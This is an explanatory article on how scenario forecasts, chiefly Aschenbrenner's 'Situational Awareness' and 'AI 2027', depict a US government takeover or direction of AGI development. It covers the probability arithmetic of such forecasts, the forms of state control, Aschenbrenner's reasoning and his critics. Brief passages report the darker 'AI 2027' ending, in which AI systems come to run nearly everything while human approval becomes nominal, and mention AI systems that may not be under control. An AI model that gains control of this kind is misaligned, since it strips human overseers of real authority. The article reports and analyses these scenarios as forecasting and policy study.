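# How scenario forecasts depict a US government takeover or direction of AGI development

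## Scenario forecasts and the ways a government can take control of AI development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. In the United States, private companies lead its development, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the federal government has mostly been a customer and an occasional regulator. Some forecasters expect the government to take a larger role within a few years. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that a government-led effort, which he called The Project, would be building AGI by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which officials join the management of a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, through a joint Oversight Committee. Other writers have since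 published their own scenarios.

These works are scenario forecasts: dated, concrete stories of how events may unfold, which their authors offer as predictions and not only as illustrations.

### Scenarios and probability forecasts

A probability forecast estimates how likely an outcome is without describing how it would happen. A full forecast of an arrival date is a distribution, with some probability on each year. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about such dates, and its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarizing their answers with two points on the distribution. In its example, the experts put a 20% chance on full automation of human work becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance on 2103. These figures don't show which company achieves this or what the President does in the meantime.

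A scenario forecast describes one possible course of events in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs by repeatedly asking what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. Kokotajlo, the lead author, told the Lawfare podcast that the scenario was one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely to the team, and that it would obviously be wrong in a number of ways.

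Why it must be wrong somewhere is a matter of arithmetic. Take an invented story with five steps. An AI company automates most of its own research. Foreign spies steal its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, so that whoever copies the file has the model. The President concludes that private companies cannot protect such systems. The government puts officials on the company's board. It then orders rival companies to hand over their chips. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

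0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

The five-step scenario has about a one-in-six chance of happening in full, even though each step is likely on its own. Adding a sixth detail, such as that the order about the chips comes in March, can only lower that chance.

The 17% is the probability of this path alone. The other 83% includes many paths to the same outcome, such as one where the spies fail but an accident alarms the President. If the government ended up with the same powers in 30% of the futures where the chain breaks, its total chance of getting them would be 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.83, or about 42%. Showing that a scenario is improbable therefore does not show that a takeover is improbable, and a likely takeover could still involve a different committee or happen in a different month than the scenario describes.

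Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, made this distinction in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the large points, including government involvement, but then had to add details that they thought were individually unlikely. For example, he gave the exact goals of the story's AI systems perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

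Lifland also warned that a forecaster who picks the most likely event at every step ends up with a story that is too calm. If there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary each month, the best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97^24). He thought that *AI 2027* probably contained too few wild events. This matters for predictions about governments because a war or a deadly accident is the kind of event that might make a President act, and a story built only from the most likely next steps will leave it out.

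Detailed scenarios can be checked against events. *AI 2027* has the Defense Department quietly scaling up its direct contracts with the leading company in late 2026, for cyber work, data analysis and research. That claim could turn out false, while "the government will become more involved in AI" hardly could. One reason *AI 2027* gives for being so specific is that people can work out years later who was right. It points to a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, which it says got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

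The chance of the full path rises as its early steps come true. If the first two of the five steps in the invented story happen, the chance doubles to about 34%, but only if the 70% estimates were sound. A forecaster may also be better at predicting some kinds of steps than others, so a correct guess about export controls or the cost of training is weak evidence that they can predict how a White House would treat a company.

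### Most likely years, median years and recommendations

Readers can also misread the year in a scenario's title or timeline by confusing the most likely year with the median. The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability, while the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two can be far apart when a forecaster thinks something may come soon but could also take decades. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the other 43% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, and the median falls in 2030.

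When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was roughly its authors' most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, gives Kokotajlo's median when *AI 2027* appeared as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. By the time of the correction, their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively. Several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, had compared the old most likely year with the newer medians, which made the change in the forecasts look larger than it was.

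Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the team began drafting the story in early 2024. The date also stayed partly because of the work needed to move the events to 2028 or 2029, which Lifland told AXRP would have been a lot.

Predicting a takeover is different from recommending one. *AI 2027* describes its goal as predictive accuracy and does not endorse even the more hopeful of its two endings as a roadmap. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government will or should centralize the work, and examines how to make such a project less dangerous. Some writers both predict and recommend a takeover, and evidence against one claim does not refute the other.

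### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

Nationalization strictly means that the state takes ownership or full command of a company or its work. Much of what the scenarios describe falls short of that. Under soft nationalization, the state directs private AI companies through contracts, security rules, orders or board seats without owning them. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024) uses the term for a process in which growing national security concerns lead the US government to take control gradually.

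The table ranks six forms of control by how much they let the government decide. "Compute" is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models.

| Form of control | What the government can do | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments and testing | Examine models before release, if the company agrees | Every decision, including whether to take part |
| Defense contracts with security conditions | Buy access, and require clearances, secure sites or limits on who sees the work | Its management, and the choice to turn the contract down |
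| Officials in the company's governance | Vote on or block decisions about training and release, from inside | Its owners and most daily work |
| Forced transfer of compute | Move chips or data-center time from one developer to another | Its staff and existing models, but less means of training new ones |
| Merged national project | Put several companies' researchers, models and compute under one command | Possibly its shares and its other businesses |
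| State ownership | Appoint managers, sell the company or shut it down | Nothing beyond compensation for the former owners |

The arrangement in the first row already exists. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, rejects licensing for advanced models and sets up a voluntary 30-day process for companies to give the government access before release. Licensing is hard to place in the ranking because it would give officials a veto over a model, which is more control than most contracts give them, without placing any official inside the company.

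A contract can let a company limit what the government does with its models, or give the government control over the company. Anthropic sold its models for government and classified use but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The term "soft nationalization" starts to fit when the government can dictate how a company works or punish it for refusing, so an ordinary software purchase is not a sign of it.

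Two legal instruments come up repeatedly. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for national defense, a power that the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) locates in Title I of the Act. The President can also allocate materials and services. Other Transaction Authority (OTA) lets the Defense Department sign research and prototype agreements outside the normal procurement rules, on terms it negotiates with the company. Unlike the DPA, OTA cannot be used to compel a company to accept a contract.

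The DPA originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act still gives the President some control over what a company produces and for whom, without making the state its owner. That may be enough for the government to take control of AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the President might compel AI companies to accept government contracts and also control the distribution of compute, so that nobody outside the government's project could train a leading model. The companies would formally remain private. Whether courts would allow this is disputed, especially if Congress has not approved it.

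The President can also use the same law for very mild measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the DPA only to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. So when the President "invokes the DPA" in a scenario, that alone doesn't show which row of the table applies.

Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, and they did lapse in October and November 2025. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service gave the next expiry date as September 30, and a stopgap text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a further extension. On October 22 Trump was using the Act again, to provide financial incentives for oil-related activities, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

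Countries can skip rows of the table, and a merged project can form gradually. In *AI 2027*, China's leadership decides in mid-2026 to nationalize AI research. At first the companies only share information. Over the following year, their best researchers merge into a collective around the leading company. The collective soon has almost half of China's AI compute and more than 80% of the country's new chips.

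Owning a company is also different from controlling it. In an online exchange about *Soft Nationalization*, one of its writers said this was an early lesson of the work and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel but got no board seat, so it has less say over Intel than it would have over an AI company through two officials on a joint management committee. In the table, state ownership means owning most or all of a company, as the government did with General Motors after its 2009 bankruptcy.

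### Four questions for every scenario

Comparing the scenarios requires answering the same questions for each: what triggers government involvement, when it happens, what form it takes, and who is in charge afterwards.

A trigger is the event or change of belief that moves the government to act. The Cairo Review essay lists four possible triggers for the United States: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Companies may also ask the government to get involved. Lifland expects them to want its help in protecting their model weights, and to fear what would follow if officials discovered that a company had hidden its best systems. The trigger tends to shape the response. Theft of a model is more likely to lead to security rules,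 and public anger to some visible form of oversight.

In judging a scenario's timing, the state of the technology when the government acts matters more than the calendar date, since most forecasters would shift the government's actions along with the AI progress that provokes them. Much depends on whether officials step in before or after the start of an intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that forecasters expect once AI systems do AI research themselves. Officials who step in after it has begun may have only months to learn what they are governing. According to *AI 2027*, the explosion could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than in its story.

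For the form, the table gives the possible answers, and a single scenario may pass through several of them.

Who commands is the hardest of the four to determine from a scenario, because the legal owner may not be the person who can halt a training run or dismiss the head of the project. The candidates in the scenarios include the President, the Defense Department, a joint committee and the company's own executives working under contract. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, humans still have the formal right to approve decisions in 2030, but by then AI systems run nearly everything and the approval counts for very little. Command can be unclear in real cases too. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. According to the Cairo Review essay, the company, its cloud provider, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised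 the decision among themselves, with no settled rule about whose decision it was.

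## The government AGI project forecast in Situational Awareness (June 2024)

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, and he published *Situational Awareness* about two months later. He says he only asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. He has also said that the company fired him for warning its board about Chinese espionage, which OpenAI denied, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Nemški genij pri UI izgubil 30 milijard dolarjev*. Aschenbrenner had entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen at the top of his class, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then worked for the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before joining the OpenAI team that studied the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI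 much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Much of the 165-page series concerns the speed of AI progress. Effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) grew about 100,000-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner expected a similar increase by 2027, with a comparable jump in ability, and so considered AGI by that year "strikingly plausible." He expected AGI to be followed by an intelligence explosion and then superintelligence. His prediction about the government depends on this timetable, which a critical review in Lawfare judged too optimistic.

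The same review pointed out that he was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*, the fund grew from $100 million to $40 billion and then lost most of it in July 2026. Anthropic is one of its largest bets, and Aschenbrenner's wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. He therefore has a financial interest in people believing that AI will advance quickly. It is less clear how he would benefit from a government project, since a merger under Pentagon direction could raise or destroy the value of his shares.

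People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for AI for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a mainstream audience, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort. An AI governance expert told Fortune (2025) that the essays were a big achievement but that their ideas were not new. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had also worked at OpenAI, told the magazine that he could imagine a general reading the essay and deciding that it required action.

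Aschenbrenner both predicts a government project and argues for one. In *The Project*, the chapter of Situational Awareness containing the forecast, he describes his main claim as descriptive, saying that the government project is coming whether people like it or not. He attaches no probability to this. In *Parting Thoughts*, he calls the series the "single most likely scenario" for the decade and says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong. His dates are therefore best read as most likely years, with wide error bars.

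### Why superintelligence becomes a military matter

The forecast rests on the claim that a country with superintelligence could defeat any country without it. Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter before the forecast. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the US-led coalition had no advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

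He then supposes that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In that case, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give a country as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He thinks it might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, for example by finding its submarines with better sensors. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of a few months might be enough.

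The Gulf War is good evidence that a large technological lead can decide a war, but not that AI can produce such a lead so quickly. The forecast may still come true if American officials merely come to fear this outcome.

They would also have to believe that China could reach AGI. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He argues that Chinese manufacturers can already make chips good enough for AI training, and that in the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. America's main advantage is its algorithms, which he thinks could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but spies could steal them. If they stole the model weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's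 "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted his prediction that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by about June 2026.

### What moves the government to act

The Project grows out of a series of developments rather than a single event. It begins with commercial shocks, as AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue and some companies reach valuations of $10 trillion. AI agents later start to do the work of remote employees. Meanwhile, leading scientists, executives and government officials come to agree that AGI is close and that superintelligence will follow.

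Aschenbrenner expects the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI at some point in this process. His examples are a model that helps novices make bioweapons and one that hacks critical systems on its own, though he allows that it might be something else. He also expects China to have started a formidable AGI effort by then, because the advances that alarm Washington should alarm Beijing too.

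The last trigger is the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading American AI companies. Aschenbrenner thinks this is fairly likely to be a major factor in the final decision, because every member of Congress and every national security official would then have a strong opinion about how the companies protect their work. He treats the infiltration as inevitable, so the main uncertainty is when it will be discovered.

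The forecast depends more on the growing consensus that AGI is near than on the demonstration or the spy scandal. Those two events could happen in either order, and one might be enough without the other, so a year with no bioweapons scare would not refute the forecast. If leading scientists and executives stayed divided about whether AGI was near, officials could treat a hacking incident as a security problem and respond with new rules for the companies, without concluding that the state had to run the whole effort.

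### Covid and the atomic bomb as precedents

Aschenbrenner cites Covid as one of two historical cases that support his prediction of a late and sudden response. In late February 2020, he could see that cases were growing exponentially and expected hospitals to collapse, but few people took the threat seriously. The mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow this pattern, with soaring company valuations alarming people as the stock-market crash did in 2020.

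The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, but other scientists thought it a remote prospect and mocked his appeals for secrecy. In 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed, and the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Little came of it at first, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, worth about $135,000 today. Szilard later believed that official sluggishness had delayed the project by at least a year.

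In 1941 the British government concluded, in a report by the physicist James Chadwick, that an atomic bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the report for months, and the United States began its full-scale effort only in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter. Aschenbrenner expects the same sequence with AGI, in which a few people understand early, evidence gradually persuades most scientists, and then the government moves all at once.

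The government's turn took weeks in 2020 and years in the case of the atomic bomb. Situational Awareness forecasts a pace for AI somewhere between the two, with Washington growing alarmed in 2026 or 2027 and the project under way by 2028 at the latest.

The government eventually acted in both cases, so they show that a slow start does not rule out a drastic response, but not how often officials ignore a warning and never change course. Officials also had a visible crisis in front of them. The war in Europe had begun in 1939, and the United States joined it in the same month that the full bomb effort started, whereas Aschenbrenner expects The Project even in peacetime. Covid was killing people in American cities by the time Congress acted. A forecast of superintelligence would give officials much less visible evidence of danger, which may be why he needs a frightening demonstration in the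 story.

The precedents are more useful for predicting when the government would act than what form its project would take. When Roosevelt's officials started the atomic bomb project, there were no private bomb makers to merge. During the pandemic, the government paid drug companies to develop and supply vaccines but left the companies in private hands, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner expects for AGI.

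### The dates

The chapter contains a rough timetable:

| Period | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI shocks the public, brings big tech companies over $100 billion a year and beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving |
| 2026/27 | The mood in Washington turns somber, and officials ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The Project gets under way |
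| 2027/28 | Companies have models trained on clusters costing over $100 billion, and AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |
| Early 2030s | The entire US arsenal is probably obsolete |

In this timetable, the government takes charge about a year before the intelligence explosion. The window for the start of The Project spans more than two years, so no one could prove the forecast wrong until the end of 2028.

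Aschenbrenner has since moved his forecast for superintelligence earlier. In a letter to investors of November 24, 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence' in 2028*. Excerpts in Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* show that he made the prediction conditional on no regulatory ban. His 2024 forecast allowed for the government project to start as late as 2028, so the two could happen in the same year. He had expected Anthropic to be absorbed into a national effort around this time, but when he wrote the letter it was still a company that his fund could invest in.

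### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner expects "a more suave orchestration" of the project than literal nationalization, though he allows that the military might employ the researchers directly. He suggests the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons under contract, as a model. The AI companies, the major cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts or something similar. The venture would have private participants but would in practice be a project of the national security state.

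The leading companies would also "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge their efforts. His precedent is the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which were voluntary on paper but would have been awkward to refuse. The merger would involve few companies, since he expects rising training costs to leave only two or three leading developers.

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar cluster at record speed, which he estimates would need about 100 gigawatts of power. The New Atlantis reports that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of GDP at their peaks, equivalent to around $100 billion a year today. Aschenbrenner expects the buildup to AGI to need about ten times as much.

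In a footnote, Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project. He does not want to repeat this, and suggests that key officials of The Project should need Senate confirmation. Secrecy on that scale would probably be impossible anyway, because Congress would have to approve the money.

Another footnote compares the plan with nuclear weapons. Private companies help make nuclear weapon components, but the government never lets a company possess a finished weapon. Companies would remain partners in building and running The Project's finished system, so Aschenbrenner calls his main version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

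Readers have still taken the forecast as a prediction of state ownership. For example, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes it as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. This overstates what Aschenbrenner says about ownership, but the mistake is understandable because his examples point to different degrees of control. Boeing and Lockheed are separate companies that have their own managers and compete for contracts. A single merged laboratory with the government "at the helm" would give the government much more control than procurement does.

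Aschenbrenner expects the companies in the national project to get their commercial freedom back after the most dangerous period has passed. He thinks they could then develop civilian uses of superintelligence while the government kept the military uses for itself, much as Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 passenger jet.

The chapter doesn't name a leader for the effort, but it includes a photograph of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project. In the closing chapter, Aschenbrenner claims that he knows everyone who could plausibly run The Project or is one introduction away from them. That suggests a leader from the AI industry, perhaps alongside a military or civilian official, but he doesn't say which of them could overrule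 the other.

### The five reasons for a government project

Aschenbrenner gives five reasons why the government has to be in charge: superintelligence's importance for defense, the need for a proper chain of command, security, safety and international stability. These reasons support his forecast only if officials accept them, and he is confident that officials will do so once they see superintelligence as a matter of national security.

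Aschenbrenner bases his defense argument on the Gulf War comparison. If superintelligence makes existing weapons obsolete, the United States has to rebuild its forces within a few years or be outmatched. It would first need defenses against threats such as superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and drone swarms that could attack the nuclear deterrent. He thinks that AGI will be more like nuclear weapons than the internet and that the government would not leave a defense project of that importance to a startup.

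Aschenbrenner bases his case for government command on who could misuse the system. He warns that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and adds in a footnote that the executive would not need employees' cooperation, since AI would have automated most of their jobs. Rogue employees could also misuse it, because the companies have so few internal controls. He points out that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. By contrast, American courts, elections and military norms have limited government power for more than two centuries, even though the armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to.

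Aschenbrenner lists generals' ability to refuse illegal orders among the checks on government power. But in the previous chapter he warns that a dictator with superintelligence could program robotic soldiers and police for perfect obedience, ending the risk of a coup or popular revolt. An American president with the same machines would also face fewer human refusals. The record of the past two centuries therefore supports government command less than he suggests, unless the project has new safeguards of its own. Senate confirmation would be one, and he thinks allied governments could provide another.

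The security argument is the most concrete, and Aschenbrenner thinks it is almost sufficient by itself. When stealing model weights is the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security, a private company probably cannot keep them safe. Researchers would need to undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a sealed facility for handling classified information), and accept limits on their freedom to leave. The AI data centers would also need physical protection that only the government can provide. But this argument supports close cooperation with the intelligence agencies, and the government could impose many of these measures on separate companies through contracts without merging them.

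Aschenbrenner argues that competing companies will find it hard to slow down for safety. The leading developer might want to spend part of its lead on making sure its systems are under control, but would fear that a rival would catch up. A merged project would remove that fear among the American companies. He doubts that ordinary regulation could manage an intelligence explosion, in which the situation might change every week. In his example, some safety tests on the next system look ambiguous, and the leaders are considering delaying a training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants people used to wartime decisions to make that choice. He is not confident that they would make it well, only that startups would do worse.

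Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty with China fanciful, because each side would have too much to gain by secretly racing ahead. For international stability, he would rather have the democracies pool their scientists and chips to build a comfortable lead. He argues that a two-year lead would let them pause for six months and stay ahead, which a two-month lead would not. They could then use the lead to enforce limits on who else may build superintelligence, as the United States did with nuclear weapons.

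### What Aschenbrenner leaves open

Aschenbrenner treats a government project as inevitable but leaves open when the government will recognize the need for one, which allies will join, and whether the project will be competent.

Aschenbrenner would prefer officials to act a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to give them time to secure the companies, train the people in charge and combine rival laboratories into one that works. If they step in when it is already under way, the project would be more chaotic, and China would already have the secrets and the weights. The precedents he cites make a late start look quite likely, and he expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted."

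Aschenbrenner imagines two international arrangements. The first is a close alliance resembling the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their parts of the chip supply chain, and NATO members additional industrial capacity. The second is a broader offer modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries, including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and receive a promise that the coalition would not use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. This offer fits better with his doubts about a treaty if the coalition makes it after securing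 its lead, when other countries would lose a lot by refusing.

Aschenbrenner considers competence perhaps the most important question, but he does not know how the project should be organized or how its checks and balances would work. He complains that hardly anyone has tried to find out. In the chapter's last footnote, he asks people who study the decline of American government research institutions to work out how to make The Project effective.

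## Objections to that forecast and the alternative of gradual control (2024–2025)

Critics began answering Aschenbrenner within weeks. Some doubted that AGI was as close as he claimed. Others accepted that it might be, but doubted that the government would respond by merging the leading companies' work into one project. Either objection lowers the odds of The Project. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 50% chance that by 2028 officials become convinced that AGI is imminent and militarily decisive, and a 40% chance that they then carry out the merger. Ignoring the small chance of a merger without that conviction, The Project has a 20% chance of happening. An objection that halves either number cuts this to 10%. A critic can therefore accept Aschenbrenner's view of the technology and still reject his forecast.

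### Whether AGI will arrive by 2027

In the Lawfare review *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024), who worked at a technology company and was about to enter law school, judged Aschenbrenner's timetable too optimistic. Kannegieter identified four "leaps of faith" in the argument: that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high schooler, that AI models can reason, that training data will not run short, and that researchers will solve hallucinations (false statements that look genuine).

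He supported these doubts with test results from the time. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. Models that had learned "A is B" often could not infer that B is A. The best model scored 43% on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles meant to be unlike anything in the training data, while people averaged 84%. Kannegieter also pointed out that much expertise was never written down, so a model could not learn it from text. He argued that an automated researcher that occasionally invents results and builds on them would soon be useless, even if it were right most of the time.

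Some of this evidence is now out of date. Later models, such as OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, scored far above 43% on the original ARC puzzles. Kannegieter treated the low scores as a sign that models could not handle unfamiliar problems, so the higher scores weaken his case considerably. His point about reliability doesn't depend on puzzle scores, though. He also never claimed the obstacles were permanent, only that overcoming them would take new tools and more time than Aschenbrenner allowed.

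If AGI comes later, the government might also respond differently. Kannegieter considered a scenario in which AGI arrives a decade later than Aschenbrenner expected. That would still be far earlier than the average forecast in a survey of AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance of automating work such as AI research by 2060. He argued that in those ten extra years scientists could make progress on safety and governments could build trust with one another, so desperate measures such as nationalizing the companies might be unnecessary. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, accepting in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly.

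Yet officials could mistakenly come to believe that AGI is imminent, and they would act on that belief. Kannegieter worried about such a mistake, warning that leaders who thought the contest was existential and would be over in a few years could justify almost anything. He compared the danger to the red scares and the domino theory that drew the United States into Vietnam. Aschenbrenner's forecast of government action could therefore prove right even if his forecast of the technology is wrong, but only if officials remained convinced while the expected breakthroughs failed to arrive.

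### Whether the need for a project predicts one

Although Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, most of his chapter argues that the country needs a government project. He writes six times in one paragraph that "we" will need the government or its involvement, and the chapter's longest section is titled "Why The Project is the only way." According to The New Atlantis, he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project.

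The need for a government AGI project makes one likely only if officials recognize the need, agree on that solution and manage to carry it out. Aschenbrenner offers little evidence that they will. He imagines a libertarian who would let Elon Musk and Sam Altman command their own nuclear arsenals, and replies that he is sure people in Washington will see things differently. He also reports that most of his San Francisco friends found the idea obvious once they had considered it, but officials, not his friends, would have to approve it. His most persuasive claim is that federal officials would certainly step in if a company developed superintelligence tomorrow. They probably would, but they might classify the model or guard the data center rather than take over the company.

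He also expects the government to be late and clumsy, which makes a merger less certain. His timetable leaves about a year between the start of The Project and the intelligence explosion. In that year, officials would have to persuade rival companies to combine, obtain trillions of dollars from Congress and move the researchers to a secure site. A government as slow as the one he describes could easily miss that deadline.

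He says he would almost never advocate heavy government involvement in technology, and that he took the same view of AGI until he joined an AI company, so his forecast does not seem to be wishful thinking. His arguments about Chinese espionage and the military balance are also some evidence that the forecast will come true, because they are the kind that national security officials tend to find convincing.

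Aschenbrenner also considers an alternative to government control, in which companies publish their models for anyone to use. He objects that this would give China American superintelligence for free and give terrorist groups the weapons it could design. He expects open models to survive but to lag a couple of years behind the best private ones. The risks he describes are a good reason for officials to restrict publication, but they could do that without merging the companies.

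The forecast's vague wording makes it hard to test. Aschenbrenner predicts "some form" of government AGI project, says the national security state will get heavily involved "in one form or another," and allows that the effort may be private in name. Almost any close relationship between the Pentagon and the AI companies could fit that description. On June 5, 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a clip from his interview with Aschenbrenner under the title *AI Nationalization is Inevitable*, although Aschenbrenner writes in the chapter that the project need not look like literal nationalization.

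Aschenbrenner's specific predictions are easier to check. He says that the leading companies will merge, that Congress will appropriate trillions and that the core researchers will move to a secure location by 2028. In May 2026 Dubach reported that there had been no merger and no such appropriation, but he called this verdict provisional because the deadlines had not passed. If rival companies still decide for themselves what to train and release at the end of 2028, the forecast will have failed. Large defense contracts would not change that, because Aschenbrenner predicted a government "at the helm," which means more than being a customer.

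### Whether the forecast helps to cause the project

Another critic, Deogin (2024), argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that the essay is persuasion rather than description, and that it makes a government project more likely by convincing people that superintelligence is a matter of national survival.

The argument relies on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book on international security. It holds that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, usually the state, and the relevant audience agrees. People then accept measures that they would normally reject. The size of the danger does not determine whether this happens. Deogin gives the example of a country whose coal plant near the border kills ten of its neighbor's citizens a year through pollution. Nobody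 would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant, but if the country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would become a real possibility.

Deogin combines this theory with a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to get governments to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity. The dangers included nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and global warming. Deogin counts several of the attempts as at least partial successes, including those to repair the ozone hole and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Where the attempts failed, Sears found that the great powers had put national security first and tried to protect themselves by outcompeting their rivals. After the Second World War, for example, they built nuclear arsenals instead of placing atomic energy under international control.

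According to Deogin, Aschenbrenner encourages the same failure with AI. The essay series mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential," only one clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity, while three refer to the race with China. *Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness*, another forum essay, also criticizes the series' nationalistic narratives, mainly for weakening its credibility. One commenter on Deogin's essay agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but felt that he had written the series as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

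The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasizes, but not whether he has changed anyone's mind. Deogin argues that communities of experts have influenced such debates before, and that AI safety researchers already hold positions in government and at influential research institutes. But Deogin concedes that outsiders may not have taken Aschenbrenner very seriously, noting that an Economist article about "situational awareness" did not mention his name. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style AGI program in November 2024, five months after his essays, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) observed that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy.

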